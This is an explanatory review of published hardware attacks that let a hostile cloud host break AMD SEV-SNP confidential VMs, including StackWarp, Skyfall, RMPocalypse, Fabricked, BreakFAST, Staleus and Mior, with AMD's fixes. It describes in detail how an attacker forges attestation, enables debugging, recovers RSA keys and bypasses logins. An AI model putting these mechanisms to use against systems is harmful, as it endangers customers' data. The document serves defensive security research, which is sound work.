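For the public demonstration, the researchers wrote a patch that made the processor's random-number instruction always return 4. Solar Designer reports that they tested it on a Zen 3 server processor, the EPYC 7B13, and a Zen 4 laptop processor, the Ryzen 9 7940HS. Cryptographic software uses random numbers to create keys, so a host that could choose them could predict a CVM's keys. To make the patch less dangerous, the researchers had it also set a flag that marks the number as invalid. Correctly written software checks this flag and rejects the number. The demonstration proved that outsiders could get the processor to accept microcode of their choosing, but the researchers did not use it to steal anything from a CVM.

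An attacker needs administrator rights on the host, outside any virtual machine. Google's write-up, quoted in a reader's comment on Tom's Hardware's *You can now jailbreak your AMD CPU*, adds that a malicious patch disappears when the power goes off, so second-hand processors are safe. These limits do little to protect the user of a CVM, because the host has administrator rights and can reload the patch after every restart. AMD rated the flaw 7.2 out of 10 (high), with a high impact on the confidentiality and integrity of a CVM. As of its bulletin, which MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) repeats, AMD had received no reports of real attacks.

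### Why the repair needed a BIOS update

Google demonstrated forged microcode patches on AMD's Zen 1 to Zen 4 processors. In April 2025, two months after the flaw became public, AMD added Zen 5 to the list of affected processors. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 5 CPUs also affected by microcode vulnerability*, the affected Zen 5 processors included server and mainstream models.

AMD's fix replaces the checking routine with one that uses a secure hash function. The new routine must be installed again every time the machine starts, because the faulty one is in the chip's read-only memory. If the operating system installed the new routine, a hostile host could load a forged patch first. AMD therefore also updated the security processor, which starts before the main cores, so that the new routine is in place before those cores can load any patch. The security processor's firmware comes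 in the same image as the BIOS, and only the server or motherboard manufacturer can supply that image.

The operator has to install the BIOS update and restart the machine. Customers can then confirm the repair from the CVM's attestation report, although some machines also needed new SEV firmware before the report would show it.

The new check also caused a compatibility problem. According to Ubuntu, a machine with an old BIOS can't verify patches signed in the new format. With an old Linux kernel, trying to load one could revert the machine to the outdated microcode in its BIOS. AMD responded with a final set of patches in the old format, dated 27 October 2025, which newer kernels select automatically when they detect an unrepaired BIOS. Such a machine keeps the fixes it had up to that date but can't load later ones from the operating system.

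EntrySign has been useful to outside researchers. In *The Angry Path to Zen*, Kollenda describes using unpatched processors to study AMD's microcode, including the contents of the read-only memory, and to write and test new patches. The vendors have never given outsiders this kind of access, and it may well lead to more findings.

### CacheWarp: discarding a CVM's writes

EntrySign let an attacker replace the microcode. In the next three cases, AMD's microcode was genuine but the core itself behaved wrongly, so AMD responded with microcode patches.

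A processor may hold a new value in its caches for some time before writing it to main memory. x86 processors have an old instruction that empties the caches without saving the changes. *CacheWarp* (2024), by researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, showed that a malicious host could use this effect to return parts of a CVM's memory to an earlier state. AMD gave the flaw a CVE number in 2023.

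The host first interrupts the CVM, then chooses which of the CVM's memory writes to keep and discards the rest. When the CVM resumes, it reads the old values from main memory, which violates SEV-SNP's freshness guarantee. The host doesn't need to break the encryption, because the CVM wrote those values earlier and they decrypt normally. The RMP's ban on host writes doesn't prevent the attack either, because the host only stops the CVM's own writes from reaching memory.

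One lost write can be enough to take over a program. Suppose a program sets a user ID field to zero, which is the administrator's ID on Linux, and then fills in the ID of the logged-in user. If the host discards the second write, the program treats an ordinary user as the administrator. A lost write can also restore an old return address, the location where a program continues after finishing a subroutine, so that the program continues in the wrong place.

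According to The Hacker News' *New StackWarp Hardware Flaw Breaks AMD SEV-SNP Protections on Zen 1–5 CPUs* (2026), CacheWarp lets an attacker who controls the hypervisor redirect programs, break into a CVM and gain administrator rights there. The attacker needs neither physical access nor the ability to read the CVM's memory. The flaw, rated medium severity (6.5), affected SEV-SNP and its predecessor, SEV-ES. AMD fixed Zen 3 processors with a microcode update that stops the host from changing a particular configuration bit, and Zen 4 processors already have the fix.

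A similar cache-discarding attack on the RMP had failed when Google's reviewers tried it in 2022, but the CVM's own data lacked the same protection.

### StackWarp: moving the stack pointer

Some of the CISPA researchers later searched for other settings that a host could misuse. A modern core can run two threads at once (hyperthreading), and the threads share most of the core's circuits. In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues ran a CVM on one thread and, from the other, changed the processor's configuration bits one after another while test programs inside the CVM checked for wrong results. Many changes crashed the machine, but changing one undocumented bit made programs in the CVM return to the wrong place.

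That bit switches the stack engine on and off. A program keeps its return addresses and many of its variables in an area of memory called the stack, and a register called the stack pointer marks the current position. The pointer has to move each time the program adds or removes an item, which happens constantly. The stack engine saves work by keeping a running total of these movements and updating the register later.

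The fault appears when the host switches off the engine while the other thread is in the middle of stack instructions. Data still reach memory, but the pointer doesn't move, and the core holds on to the missing movement. When the host switches the engine on again, the core applies the whole movement at once:

new stack pointer = old stack pointer ± Δ

The host can choose Δ. It builds up the movement with its own code, checks that the core holds the right amount, puts the CVM on that thread, and switches the engine back on. Zhang and colleagues produced shifts of up to 640 bytes. Of 100 attempts to hit a chosen point in a CVM's program, 92 hit it exactly, and none crashed the CVM or the host.

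They used the shift in four attacks. In the first, they recovered a 2048-bit RSA private key from a CVM that signed messages on request. The public key contains N, the product of two secret primes p and q. To save time, the signing software computes one half of the signature modulo p and the other half modulo q, then combines them. Zhang and colleagues obtained a correct signature S, asked for the same message again, and disturbed only the half that uses p. The faulty signature Ŝ still agrees with S modulo q, so S − Ŝ is a multiple of q but not of p. Therefore

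q = gcd(S − Ŝ, N)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor, which a computer finds almost instantly. Dividing N by q gives p, and the two primes give the private key. They injected the fault at a randomly chosen point in the calculation, without analysing the program, and 49 of 100 attempts produced a usable faulty signature. Each attempt took less than a tenth of a second.

The second attack got past the password check in OpenSSH, the standard program for remote logins. OpenSSH calls a subroutine to fetch the stored password record, then checks the typed password against it. The host moved the stack pointer just before the subroutine finished, so the subroutine skipped the comparison and returned directly to the code that checks the comparison's result. That code treats any nonzero value as success, and the subroutine had returned a nonzero value. The attack worked in 7 of 10 attempts.

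The other two attacks started from an ordinary user account inside the virtual machine. One made sudo, a program that grants administrator rights, act as if the administrator had called it, and worked in 16 of 20 attempts. The other made the kernel run instructions chosen by the attacker, and worked in all 10 attempts. However, Zhang and colleagues ran this second attack on a laptop processor that, according to their own table of tested chips, cannot run it against SEV. The result shows that the technique works against a kernel, but not that they ran it against a CVM.

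The team confirmed the underlying fault on eight processors, from Zen 1 to Zen 5, but only two of them, an older Zen 2 server processor and a Zen 4 one, the EPYC 9124, supported SEV. They attacked OpenSSH and sudo on the EPYC 9124. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists Zen 2 servers as unaffected, probably because it covers only SEV-SNP, which they don't offer. The team's one Zen 5 chip was a desktop model, but AMD's bulletin lists Zen 5 servers as affected.

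AMD scored the flaw 3.2 (low) on one version of the industry's severity scale and 4.6 (medium) on a newer version. Both scores assume a limited effect on integrity and no loss of confidentiality, which is hard to reconcile with a stolen private key and a bypassed login. The scores may describe only the first effect, a changed register. A customer who filtered security notices by severity could easily have missed this one.

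Server operators could get the fix in July 2025 as a microcode patch or in a BIOS package. The attestation report shows a customer whether the microcode is recent enough. Turning off hyperthreading also prevents the attack, because the host then has no second thread to work from. One of the researchers told The Hacker News that operators should consider turning it off for CVMs whose integrity is especially important. AMD designed a setting that keeps the second thread idle while a CVM runs, and the attestation report includes it. Zhang and colleagues expected this setting to stop StackWarp but couldn't test it because Linux's standard hypervisor didn't support it yet.

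Software inside the CVM can do less to stop these attacks. AMD's shadow stack feature keeps a second copy of return addresses and stops a program when the two copies differ. It would have caught the attack on the kernel, but not the one on sudo, which changed data without altering return addresses.

### Skyfall: reading what the core leaves behind

CacheWarp and StackWarp change what a CVM does, whereas Skyfall lets a host read a CVM's data directly. A team from ETH Zurich and Google disclosed Skyfall in November 2026. It builds on transient scheduler attacks, a group of flaws in AMD processors, disclosed in July 2025, that leak data through the timing of instructions.

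These flaws involve a shortcut in the cache. Each piece of memory can sit in one of several slots. To save the time and energy of checking them all, the processor computes a short tag from the address and uses it to guess the slot. Two addresses can have the same tag, so the processor must still compare the full address afterwards. Until it does, it may speculatively work with data from the wrong slot, and an attacker can learn about that data from how long the following instructions take.

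Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical ones. The earlier attacks relied on two virtual addresses with the same tag. *SKYFALL* explains that the processor also computes tags for physical addresses and for its own internal memory. An attacker can therefore pick an ordinary virtual address whose tag matches that of protected data and make the processor guess the slot that holds that data.

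The attacker also needs the protected data to be in the cache. AMD's earlier fixes normally clear this data, but the team found a case where they don't. When a hypervisor starts or resumes a CVM, the processor loads the CVM's saved registers. If the hypervisor deliberately makes this fail, the processor skips the usual cleanup and leaves part of the saved state in the cache, where the hypervisor can read it.

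As with StackWarp, the attacker needs control of the hypervisor but no physical access. The team tested the attack on EPYC server processors. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), they recovered saved register values and a disk-encryption key from a test CVM. To make the key easier to catch, they altered the CVM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. A real host couldn't change a customer's kernel without changing its launch digest. The team says the host could instead use SEV-Step, a technique for running a CVM one instruction at a time, and wait until the key appears. That is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues used single-stepping successfully, but it is harder than the attack the team demonstrated.

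The team also recovered decrypted microcode patches and data from system management mode. Recovering the patches gives outsiders another way to study code that AMD distributes only in encrypted form.

AMD assigned the flaw CVE-2026-40671. AMD lists a microcode fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server manufacturers the matching BIOS package in November.

### Intel's processors have had the same kind of flaw

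These examples all concern AMD, partly because researchers have found good ways to study its chips. Zhang and colleagues also ran their search on an Intel Xeon with TDX and found crashes but nothing they could exploit. This rules out an exact equivalent of StackWarp on that chip, but not other flaws.

In *ÆPIC Leak* (2022), Borrello, Kogler and colleagues described a serious flaw in the part of the core that handles interrupts on several recent Intel processors. Software reads this part's settings through a range of memory addresses, some of which have no defined contents. Reading those undefined addresses returned leftover data from a buffer between two levels of cache, so the attacker didn't need to measure timing or infer anything.

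Reading those addresses requires administrator rights, so the bug mattered mainly for SGX. The researchers extracted encryption keys from SGX enclaves within seconds, including the keys SGX uses to sign attestation reports. Intel issued a microcode update.

Before EntrySign, researchers had already found ways to bypass the signature check on microcode patches for Intel's low-power Atom processors and had written their own patches. EntrySign made this possible on modern high-performance processors too.

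### What a microcode update can and cannot repair

Updates work best when the flaw depends on something the host has no good reason to do. CacheWarp and StackWarp both relied on configuration bits that customers' software never uses. Zhang and colleagues expected that blocking access to the StackWarp bit would not reduce performance, and operators could load AMD's patch without waiting for a new BIOS.

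A fix that blocks only the known route to a flaw may not last. About sixteen months after transient scheduler attacks became public, Skyfall exploited gaps in the defences against them. The weakness in the cache's predictions was still there, and Skyfall reached it through physical addresses and failed starts.

No update can change the read-only memory in chips AMD has already sold, so the EntrySign fix must be loaded again at every boot, and later fixes may depend on it. The Skyfall patch is newer than the last set of patches AMD issued in the old format, so a server without the EntrySign BIOS update probably could not load it from the operating system and would remain open to both attacks.

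Some fixes also depend on other software. Fixing another AMD processor flaw requires a Windows update, according to the Microsoft notice reproduced in Mondoo's *CVE-2025-54518*. *Chipmaker Patch Tuesday* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Intel and AMD disclosed more than 200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, including critical flaws in Intel's TDX software, and that some fixes were pending or unavailable.

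The vendor may also decide not to issue a fix. In August 2026, the Tom's Hardware article *Just one instruction on AMD's 2015-era CPUs cracks open secret memory areas* described a setting on AMD chips from about 2011 to 2015 that exposes the security processor's memory and the microcode patch memory. AMD replied that those chips were out of security support. They are too old to run SEV-SNP, but today's servers will eventually lose security support too.

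Another team at ETH Zurich found that the stack engine can reveal information about a program's secrets through a side channel. AMD leaves it to programmers to defend against this. In *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025), it recommended existing practices, such as writing code whose running time and memory accesses don't depend on secret data. Writing code this way does not protect against StackWarp, which changes a program's execution whether or not the program's timing reveals anything.

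An update also cannot protect secrets that a host has already read. If a host used Skyfall to copy a disk key before the operator installed the patch, the host can still use that key to decrypt any copy of the disk it kept. The customer can re-encrypt the disk under a new key, but that protects only data written afterward.

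## Can the host mislead the security processor?

A hostile host can mislead AMD's security processor even when the chip runs genuine firmware and microcode. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published five attacks that interfere with how the security processor reads and writes main memory. Each gives the host access to a CVM's data. The attacker needs software control of the server and, for two of the attacks, a plug-in device such as a graphics card. None of the attacks requires opening the processor or tapping the memory bus.

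### The table that protects itself

SEV-SNP depends on the host being unable to edit the RMP, the table that records who owns each page of memory. The table is far too large to fit on the processor chip, so AMD keeps it in main memory. The host can't write to the pages that hold the table because the table's own entries mark them as belonging to the firmware.

At start-up, though, the RMP is blank memory, with no entries to block access. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) calls this a catch-22, because the RMP needs a finished RMP to protect it. AMD has the security processor set up the table. The host sets aside the memory and requests initialisation. The security processor then checks the machine's settings, blocks other writes to that memory, fills in the table and switches on the RMP checks in the main cores.

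If the host can corrupt one well-chosen entry during this process, it can take over the whole table. The first 16 KiB of the table hold other records. After that comes one 16-byte entry for each 4,096-byte page of memory, so the entry for the page at address x is at

S + 16 KiB + x/256

where S is the start of the table. Somewhere in the table, one entry lies on the very page it protects. Its address is the solution of

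x = S + 16 KiB + x/256

If the host changes that entry to mark the page as its own, it can write to every other entry on the page. Those entries protect neighbouring pages of the table, so the host can change them to gain write access to those pages too, and repeat this until it can write to the whole table. According to the researchers' web page, *RMPocalypse* (2025), the initial change is eight bytes.

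### From a writable page to a customer's data

The host's next target is usually the control page that the security processor keeps in main memory for each CVM. This page holds the CVM's launch digest and policy, including the bit that allows debugging. The security processor encrypts the page with its own key, but it doesn't check whether anyone has altered the encrypted data. Only the RMP keeps the host from overwriting the page.

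To turn on debugging, the host changes the encrypted 16-byte block that contains the debugging bit. It can't choose what the altered block will decrypt to, but the result is effectively random, so the bit comes out as "allowed" half the time. The host asks for a debugging operation to see whether it worked and tries again if it didn't. The chance of success within n attempts is

1 − (1/2)ⁿ

which is 99.9% for ten attempts. The security processor will then decrypt any of the CVM's memory for the host, or write to it. The customer has already received an attestation report that correctly showed debugging as off, and the host can restore the original control page afterwards.

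The same weakness allows a forged attestation. The host boots the customer's genuine image and copies the encrypted digest from its control page. It then boots an altered image, perhaps with a backdoor. The encryption depends on the physical address, so the host puts the new control page at the same address as the old one. Before the CVM requests its report, the host replaces the new digest with the copied one. The security processor then uses its real key to sign a report that describes the genuine image, and the customer sends the disk key to a machine running the altered image.

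### How the security processor reaches memory

An AMD server processor consists of several pieces of silicon joined by an internal network, or interconnect, that AMD calls Infinity Fabric. The interconnect's data plane carries requests to memory and devices, and its control plane carries the settings of nearly every component on the chip.

The security processor is a small Arm core that uses a different bus standard from the rest of the chip, so a bridge has to translate its requests. They then pass through a hub that also serves devices:

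security processor → bridge → I/O hub → data fabric → memory controller → main memory

Devices such as network and graphics cards also occupy ranges of addresses. The data fabric therefore has one set of rules for addresses that lead to memory and another for addresses that lead to devices. When the machine boots, the security processor writes the memory rules and locks them. The motherboard's untrusted UEFI writes the device rules, because they depend on the board and on what is plugged into it. The UEFI should then send the security processor a request to lock the device rules too.

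The main cores label each request as meant for memory or for a device, and the data fabric follows the label. Schlüter and colleagues found that the fabric handles the security processor's requests differently. It first checks whether a device rule matches the address, and uses the memory rules only if none does. A device rule that overlaps with real memory can therefore divert the security processor's requests without affecting those of the main cores.

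### RMPocalypse: a false entry left in the cache

The first of the five attacks writes to the RMP during initialisation, without changing the interconnect's settings. AMD's source code describes two barriers that protect the table's memory during this period. One is meant to stop the main cores from writing to it, and the other is meant to discard any writes that reach the memory controller. Schlüter and Shinde ran a program on the host that wrote to the table repeatedly during initialisation, which takes about 234 milliseconds, and their value appeared in the finished table.

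To find out why, the researchers first tested whether the security processor's writes failed to update the cores' caches. An experiment on a Zen 3 chip suggested that the writes did update them. The researchers then sent their own writes directly to memory, bypassing the caches. None got through, so the barrier at the memory was working. Cached writes did get through, even after the researchers cleared the cores' stored access permissions in case AMD had failed to do so. They concluded that the barrier at the cores was missing or inactive.

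The attack starts during initialisation, when a core writes a false entry for the reverse map table (RMP) into its own cache. The memory barrier prevents the cache from writing the entry to memory, but doesn't delete it. When the security processor has finished the RMP, it lifts the barrier, and the cores start to check writes against the RMP. The check happens only when a core writes to its cache, so it misses the false entry, which is already there. The host then flushes the cache, and the false entry replaces the correct one in memory.

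The attacker needs only control of the hypervisor. The overwrite worked every time on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips, the only generations that supported SEV-SNP. Ten attempts at turning on debugging took at most 7.2 milliseconds.

Schlüter and Shinde also restored a CVM's old register values, which returned a counter inside it to an earlier value, and ran their own code in a CVM's kernel. To run their code, they sent it to the CVM in a network packet. They had the security processor move the packet's page to the address of some kernel code, copied the encrypted result, moved everything back, and wrote the copy over the kernel code. They already knew the packet's location in memory. A real attacker would have to find it, which earlier research had shown to be possible.

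The researchers reported the flaw to AMD in February 2025. AMD assigned it CVE-2025-0033 and released fixes, as The Hacker News (2025) reported in October. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* gives its severity as 6.0 out of 10. The score is only medium, even though the attack defeats all of SEV-SNP's guarantees, probably because the attacker must already have administrator rights on the host.

### Fabricked: writes that never arrive

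Fabricked, which became public in April 2026, corrupts the RMP by preventing the security processor from writing it. Schlüter and colleagues modified a motherboard's UEFI so that it never asked the security processor to lock the device rules. When they left out only that request, the machine restarted before loading an operating system. When they also left out a later message reporting that booting was complete, the machine started normally with the rules still unlocked.

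Just before requesting initialisation, the host adds a device rule that routes the RMP's addresses to a part of the chip where no device responds. The security processor writes the RMP, but the data fabric follows the device rule and discards the writes. Initialisation finishes without an error, and the host then removes the rule. The RMP still holds whatever the host wrote there beforehand, including the entries that should have protected the RMP itself.

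Two faults made this possible. The firmware didn't check that the UEFI had locked the device rules, and the data fabric applied those rules to requests that the security processor had marked as meant for memory. The researchers couldn't tell whether the second fault was a hardware bug, a design choice or the result of the marking being lost on the way. As a safeguard, the firmware built a map of the machine's memory and checked that the RMP didn't overlap with any device, but the host could change the rules without changing the map.

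The attacker must control the UEFI as well as the hypervisor. Some motherboards accept only firmware signed by their manufacturer, which would stop an ordinary intruder from installing a modified version. This check does not help much against the cloud provider, since large providers often have their own motherboards and AMD's threat model treats the manufacturer as untrusted.

Schlüter and colleagues tested the attack only on a Zen 5 chip, the EPYC 9135. They had no suitable motherboard for Zen 3 or Zen 4, and didn't want to risk ruining a rented cloud server with faulty firmware. In 1,006 runs, turning on debugging took 1.97 attempts and 1.59 milliseconds on average, and never more than 21 attempts. The forged attestation worked every time. They reported the flaw in August 2025. AMD assigned it CVE-2025-54510 and has since fixed it.

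### BreakFAST: borrowing the security processor's privileges

The BreakFAST attack, from May 2026, works on a machine with an unmodified UEFI and a correctly initialised RMP. *BREAKFAST* (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) describes it as a confused deputy attack, in which an attacker with few rights gets a component with more rights to act on the attacker's behalf.

Requests on the interconnect carry a privilege level from 0, the highest, to 7. The security processor has level 0, microcode has level 2, and the host's software has level 7, which gives it access to only some of the control plane's settings. However, several components on the chip have a window, a range of ordinary addresses through which others can reach the component. The host can choose where each window goes. It can read through the windows, but when the researchers tried to write through them, many values didn't change.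 They suspected that the host lacked the necessary privileges, so they arranged for the security processor to do the writing:

1. The host starts a CVM of its own with debugging allowed, which is a legitimate thing to do.
2. It moves a component's window so that it overlaps with a page of that CVM's memory.
3. It uses the debugging service to request a write to that page. The security processor confirms that the page belongs to the CVM and that debugging is allowed, and sends the write with level 0 privileges.
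4. The I/O hub sees that the address falls inside the window and delivers the write to the component instead of to memory.

One component gives access to the control plane. Its window shows 1 MiB of the control plane's 4 GiB address space at a time, and a second component selects which 1 MiB to show. By writing to both, the host can use the security processor's privileges to access any setting. Most of these settings are undocumented, and some might control the chip's voltage, so Giersfeld and colleagues changed only those that appear in AMD's published source code. They turned off the RMP checks that normally apply to plug-in devices. A graphics card under the host's control could then overwrite a victim's control page, although the RMP was intact and still applied to the main cores.

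The researchers confirmed the attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5 server chips. Turning off the checks took about 133 milliseconds, and the host needs to do this only once per boot. They then turned on debugging 100,000 times without a failure, taking 3.2 milliseconds on average and about 25 at most. The forged attestation also succeeded every time. To keep the victim from noticing, the host pauses the CVM during the attack and restores its control page before letting it continue. AMD received the report in September 2025 and assigned CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972.

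### Staleus: two versions of the same memory

In *STALEUS* (Schlüter and Shinde, June 2026), the security processor's requests go to the right place, but the attack targets coherence, the mechanism that gives all parts of the chip a consistent view of memory. When a component requests data from memory, the hardware normally checks whether one of the cores has a newer version in its cache. Some devices may skip this check to save time. A setting in the security processor's bridge determines whether its requests skip the check, and the host could change that setting at any time.

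With the check turned off, the security processor can read outdated data from memory while a newer version is still in a cache. After the security processor writes to memory, a cache that still holds older data for the same address can also overwrite the new data.

AMD had not documented the setting for its server processors. Schlüter and Shinde found a similar setting in Linux code for AMD's 2017 graphics chips, which use the same type of interconnect. They searched the server chip's control plane for the default value from that code, then flipped the likely bits until the security processor malfunctioned.

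The main attack gives one CVM two control pages. The host first boots a CVM with debugging allowed, copies its encrypted control page and shuts it down. It then boots the customer's CVM without tampering and gives it the same internal identification number as the first. Attestation succeeds, and the host does not alter this CVM's control page.

Next, the host writes its saved copy to the address it came from, leaving the data in a core's cache. It hands that page over to the security processor, turns off the coherence check and requests a new control page there. The security processor writes a blank control page to memory, but the copy stays in the cache and overwrites the blank page when the cache empties. The host now has a second, valid control page with the customer's CVM number and debugging allowed. The attack works every time because the host replays a complete page instead of relying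 on chance to flip the debugging bit.

In another experiment, the host discarded random numbers that a CVM's kernel had written to a program's memory. This left the program with the memory's old contents, from which it might make predictable keys. The researchers also changed code in a CVM's kernel, though for simplicity their replacement code was already inside the CVM at the start.

The attacker needs control of the hypervisor but not of the UEFI or any device. Schlüter and Shinde demonstrated the attack on Zen 4 and Zen 5. Changing what looked like the same setting on Zen 3 had no effect, perhaps because another part of that chip forces the coherence check. They reported the flaw in September 2025. According to their web page about the attack, *Staleus* (2026), AMD accepted the flaw as within SEV-SNP's scope and issued an advisory under CVE-2025-54509.

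### Mior: a graphics card in place of memory

Mior, which became public in November 2026, also corrupts the RMP during initialisation. The Hacker News reports that the team at ETH Zurich redirected the security processor's writes to the memory of a graphics card that the team controlled. The team believes that the security processor reads the values back to check them. That check would fail if the writes vanished, as in Fabricked, but a graphics card can store the values and return them correctly.

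Initialisation therefore finished without errors but left part of the real RMP uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself. The host could then rewrite the table. The team turned on debugging in a CVM and used it to read and change the CVM's memory, succeeding in all 1,000 attempts. It also forged an attestation report. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. This optional feature stops the host from reading a CVM's memory even in encrypted form.

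Mior requires more than the other attacks. The attacker must control the hypervisor and the UEFI and have a plug-in device such as a graphics card, which a cloud operator could easily install. The team ran the attack on one Zen 5 chip. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected but could not test them because it had no machines of those generations whose UEFI it could modify. AMD lists corrected SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 and planned to supply server manufacturers with the corresponding platform firmware in December.

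| Attack | Root cause | What the attacker controls | Server chips tested | Success rate | Demonstrated results | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMPocalypse (October 2025) | Cores can cache false RMP entries during initialisation | Hypervisor | Zen 3, 4 and 5 | 100% | Debug access, forged attestation, old registers restored, code injection | CVE-2025-0033; fixes released |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Firmware doesn't check that device rules are locked; those rules override memory rules | Hypervisor and UEFI | Zen 5 | 100% (1,006 runs for debug access) | Debug access, forged attestation | CVE-2025-54510; fix released |
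| BreakFAST (May 2026) | Host can place component windows over memory; security processor's requests reach them with full privileges | Hypervisor and a device with direct access to memory | Zen 4 and 5 | 100% (100,000 runs for debug access) | Debug access, forged attestation | CVE-2025-61971 and CVE-2025-61972 |
| Staleus (June 2026) | Host can turn off the security processor's coherence check | Hypervisor | Zen 4 and 5 | 100% | Debug access, code injection, discarded writes | CVE-2025-54509; advisory issued |
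| Mior (November 2026) | Host can redirect initialisation writes to a device that returns them correctly | Hypervisor, UEFI and a plug-in device | Zen 5 | 100% (1,000 runs for debug access) | Debug access, forged attestation | SEV firmware dated August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

### Why one repair did not remove the next flaw

The first four attacks exploited flaws that existed at the same time, although their publication dates suggest that researchers kept finding ways round AMD's repairs. AMD had reports of all four by the end of September 2025, before any of them were public. All four worked on the same model of Zen 5 processor with the same versions of the SEV firmware and microcode, which were the latest available when the researchers reported RMPocalypse in February 2025. A fully updated machine of that model therefore had at least four separate flaws at that time,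 each of which could be used to break SEV-SNP completely.

This also means that the papers on Fabricked, BreakFAST and Staleus didn't test those attacks against a machine with the RMPocalypse fix. There is a strong case that the attacks would still work, because their causes are different. A fix for RMPocalypse has to keep false entries in the main cores' caches from reaching the table. Fabricked doesn't need the cores to write to the table during initialisation, because the security processor's own writes are misdirected. BreakFAST and Staleus can begin after initialisation has finished correctly.

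Locking the data fabric's device rules, the obvious remedy for Fabricked, wouldn't stop BreakFAST or Staleus either. BreakFAST diverts requests in the I/O hub, before they reach the data fabric. Staleus doesn't divert requests, so even a perfect check of their destination wouldn't detect the attack.

The Mior team told The Hacker News that the flaw is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix, and that the attack also worked on firmware from before that fix. AMD's fix for Fabricked evidently left another way to redirect the initialisation writes.

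Fabricked and BreakFAST both depend on the interconnect sending a device requests that the security processor marked for memory. If AMD could make the hardware enforce that mark, both attacks would fail, and Mior probably would too. Schlüter and colleagues could not say whether this deeper repair would take a small correction or a new generation of processors, whereas adding a lock check to the firmware is much easier.

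Many settings also remain unexamined. When Schlüter and Shinde scanned the control plane from the host, they found about 8.6 million registers on Zen 5 that returned values other than the usual ones for an empty or forbidden address. They also found several more that, when altered, sent the security processor's memory requests to devices and made the processor time out. The researchers didn't turn this into an attack, but thought that someone who knew the chip better might.

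A systematic search is slow because a bad setting can crash the whole machine, and restarting takes about five minutes. Schlüter and Shinde calculated that scanning just one of the control plane's 4,096 sections would take two and a half years in the worst case, where every access caused a crash. AMD's engineers are far better placed to search these settings than the outsiders who have been finding the flaws, because they have documentation and debugging tools that outsiders lack.

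Customers, meanwhile, had to wait about nine months between the Staleus report and its publication. Schlüter and colleagues point out that cloud providers have to learn about a flaw early to install the fix, but are also the potential attackers in this threat model.

### What the researchers propose instead

Giersfeld and colleagues group Fabricked and BreakFAST as interconnect corruption attacks, in which an untrusted host reconfigures the interconnect to defeat the protections that depend on it. Staleus is in the same group, and Mior fits the description. RMPocalypse falls outside the group because it exploits a gap between two memory barriers without reconfiguring the interconnect.

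Schlüter and Shinde argue for the broadest remedy, which is never to let a less privileged component control how a more privileged one sends or receives data. This would rule out the Staleus setting, the movable windows in BreakFAST and the open device rules in Fabricked, without anyone having to discover each one first.

AMD can't simply block untrusted software from the interconnect, because the address ranges for devices differ from one machine to another. Intel handles this by supplying signed software for particular platforms. If AMD continues to let the motherboard's firmware set these ranges, it will have to lock the resulting configuration and then check it.

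If the firmware locks the rules without checking them again, a hostile UEFI can set up a harmful overlap beforehand, and the lock will then keep it in place. Schlüter and colleagues therefore want the security processor to rebuild its map of memory after the lock. For the windows in BreakFAST, Giersfeld and colleagues want the lock to be in place before any untrusted code runs and to cover components that AMD hasn't publicly documented.

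They also propose that the security processor drop its special privileges when it carries out an ordinary request for the host. Copying a page for debugging, for example, does not require the right to change the control plane. With lower privileges, a diverted write would fail as the host's own writes do. This would limit the damage from undiscovered routing mistakes, but it might require new hardware.

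A simpler defence would make some of the attacks harder without removing their causes. A legitimate host never needs the RMP's own pages marked as anything but firmware pages, so the security processor could check those entries every time the host calls it. In 2022, Google's reviewers suggested periodic checks of the RMP. Schlüter and Shinde warn that a host could evade such a check by changing the entries at the right moment. The check also wouldn't detect BreakFAST or Staleus, which leave those entries intact.

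The researchers couldn't test most of these proposals, because they involve AMD's signed firmware or the chip itself.

### Whether Intel and Arm are exposed

Staleus does not apply to Intel TDX or Arm CCA. It works by giving the main cores and a separate security processor different views of memory, and neither design bases its security on such a processor. Intel's TDX Module and Arm CCA's trusted firmware both run on the main cores. Neither design has an equivalent bridge on which the host could turn off coherence for the component that manages CVMs.

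This reasoning rules out Staleus, but not every attack on an interconnect. Intel's chips also have internal control networks and a separate processor, the Management Engine, with access to many internal buses. Giersfeld and colleagues could not determine whether a host could misuse it in the same way, because Intel keeps the details secret. They note that earlier researchers found an undocumented instruction in several Intel processors that gives highly privileged access to some of these networks.

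Arm leaves more of the design to chipmakers, some of which add their own security processors. Whether such a processor could undermine CCA will depend on the chip. Giersfeld and colleagues had no commercial CCA processor to test when they wrote their paper.

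## What does attestation prove if old firmware can be broken?

A fix helps the user of a CVM only if the user can tell that the machine has it. The host controls the motherboard's flash memory, where the security processor's firmware is stored, so it may be able to carry out a rollback attack, restoring the version from before the fix. In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD promised that an older version of the trusted components "cannot fake being a newer TCB," so the attestation report would show that the firmware was old.

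The guarantee has to hold even when an attacker fully controls the old firmware and can read every secret it has. Otherwise, after a single serious bug, no later report from that chip can be trusted, because a compromised machine can falsely report that it has the fix.

### The key that never changed

AMD's first two versions of SEV did not offer this protection. The firmware computed each chip's signing key from a 32-byte secret in the chip's fuses, and that key stayed the same for the chip's whole life. The firmware's version number was only self-reported.

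In *Insecure Until Proven Updated*, Buhren, Werling and Seifert (2019) found a flaw in how the security processor on first-generation EPYC servers checked signatures. They used it to load modified SEV firmware that could read all of the security processor's memory, and extracted the private signing keys of three chips.

AMD had already fixed the mistake, but the chips still accepted the vulnerable version because it had a valid AMD signature. AMD could have revoked the key that signed the old firmware. The researchers checked ten firmware images from five motherboard makers and found no sign that it had. Even after revocation, a stolen chip key would have stayed valid for as long as the chip existed.

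With one such key, a cloud provider could pass off an unprotected server as an SEV machine. An attacker could also pose as the destination of a live migration and receive the keys to a CVM that was running on another, fully patched server. Buhren and colleagues proposed mixing the firmware's version numbers into the signing key, and AMD introduced a similar design with SEV-SNP.

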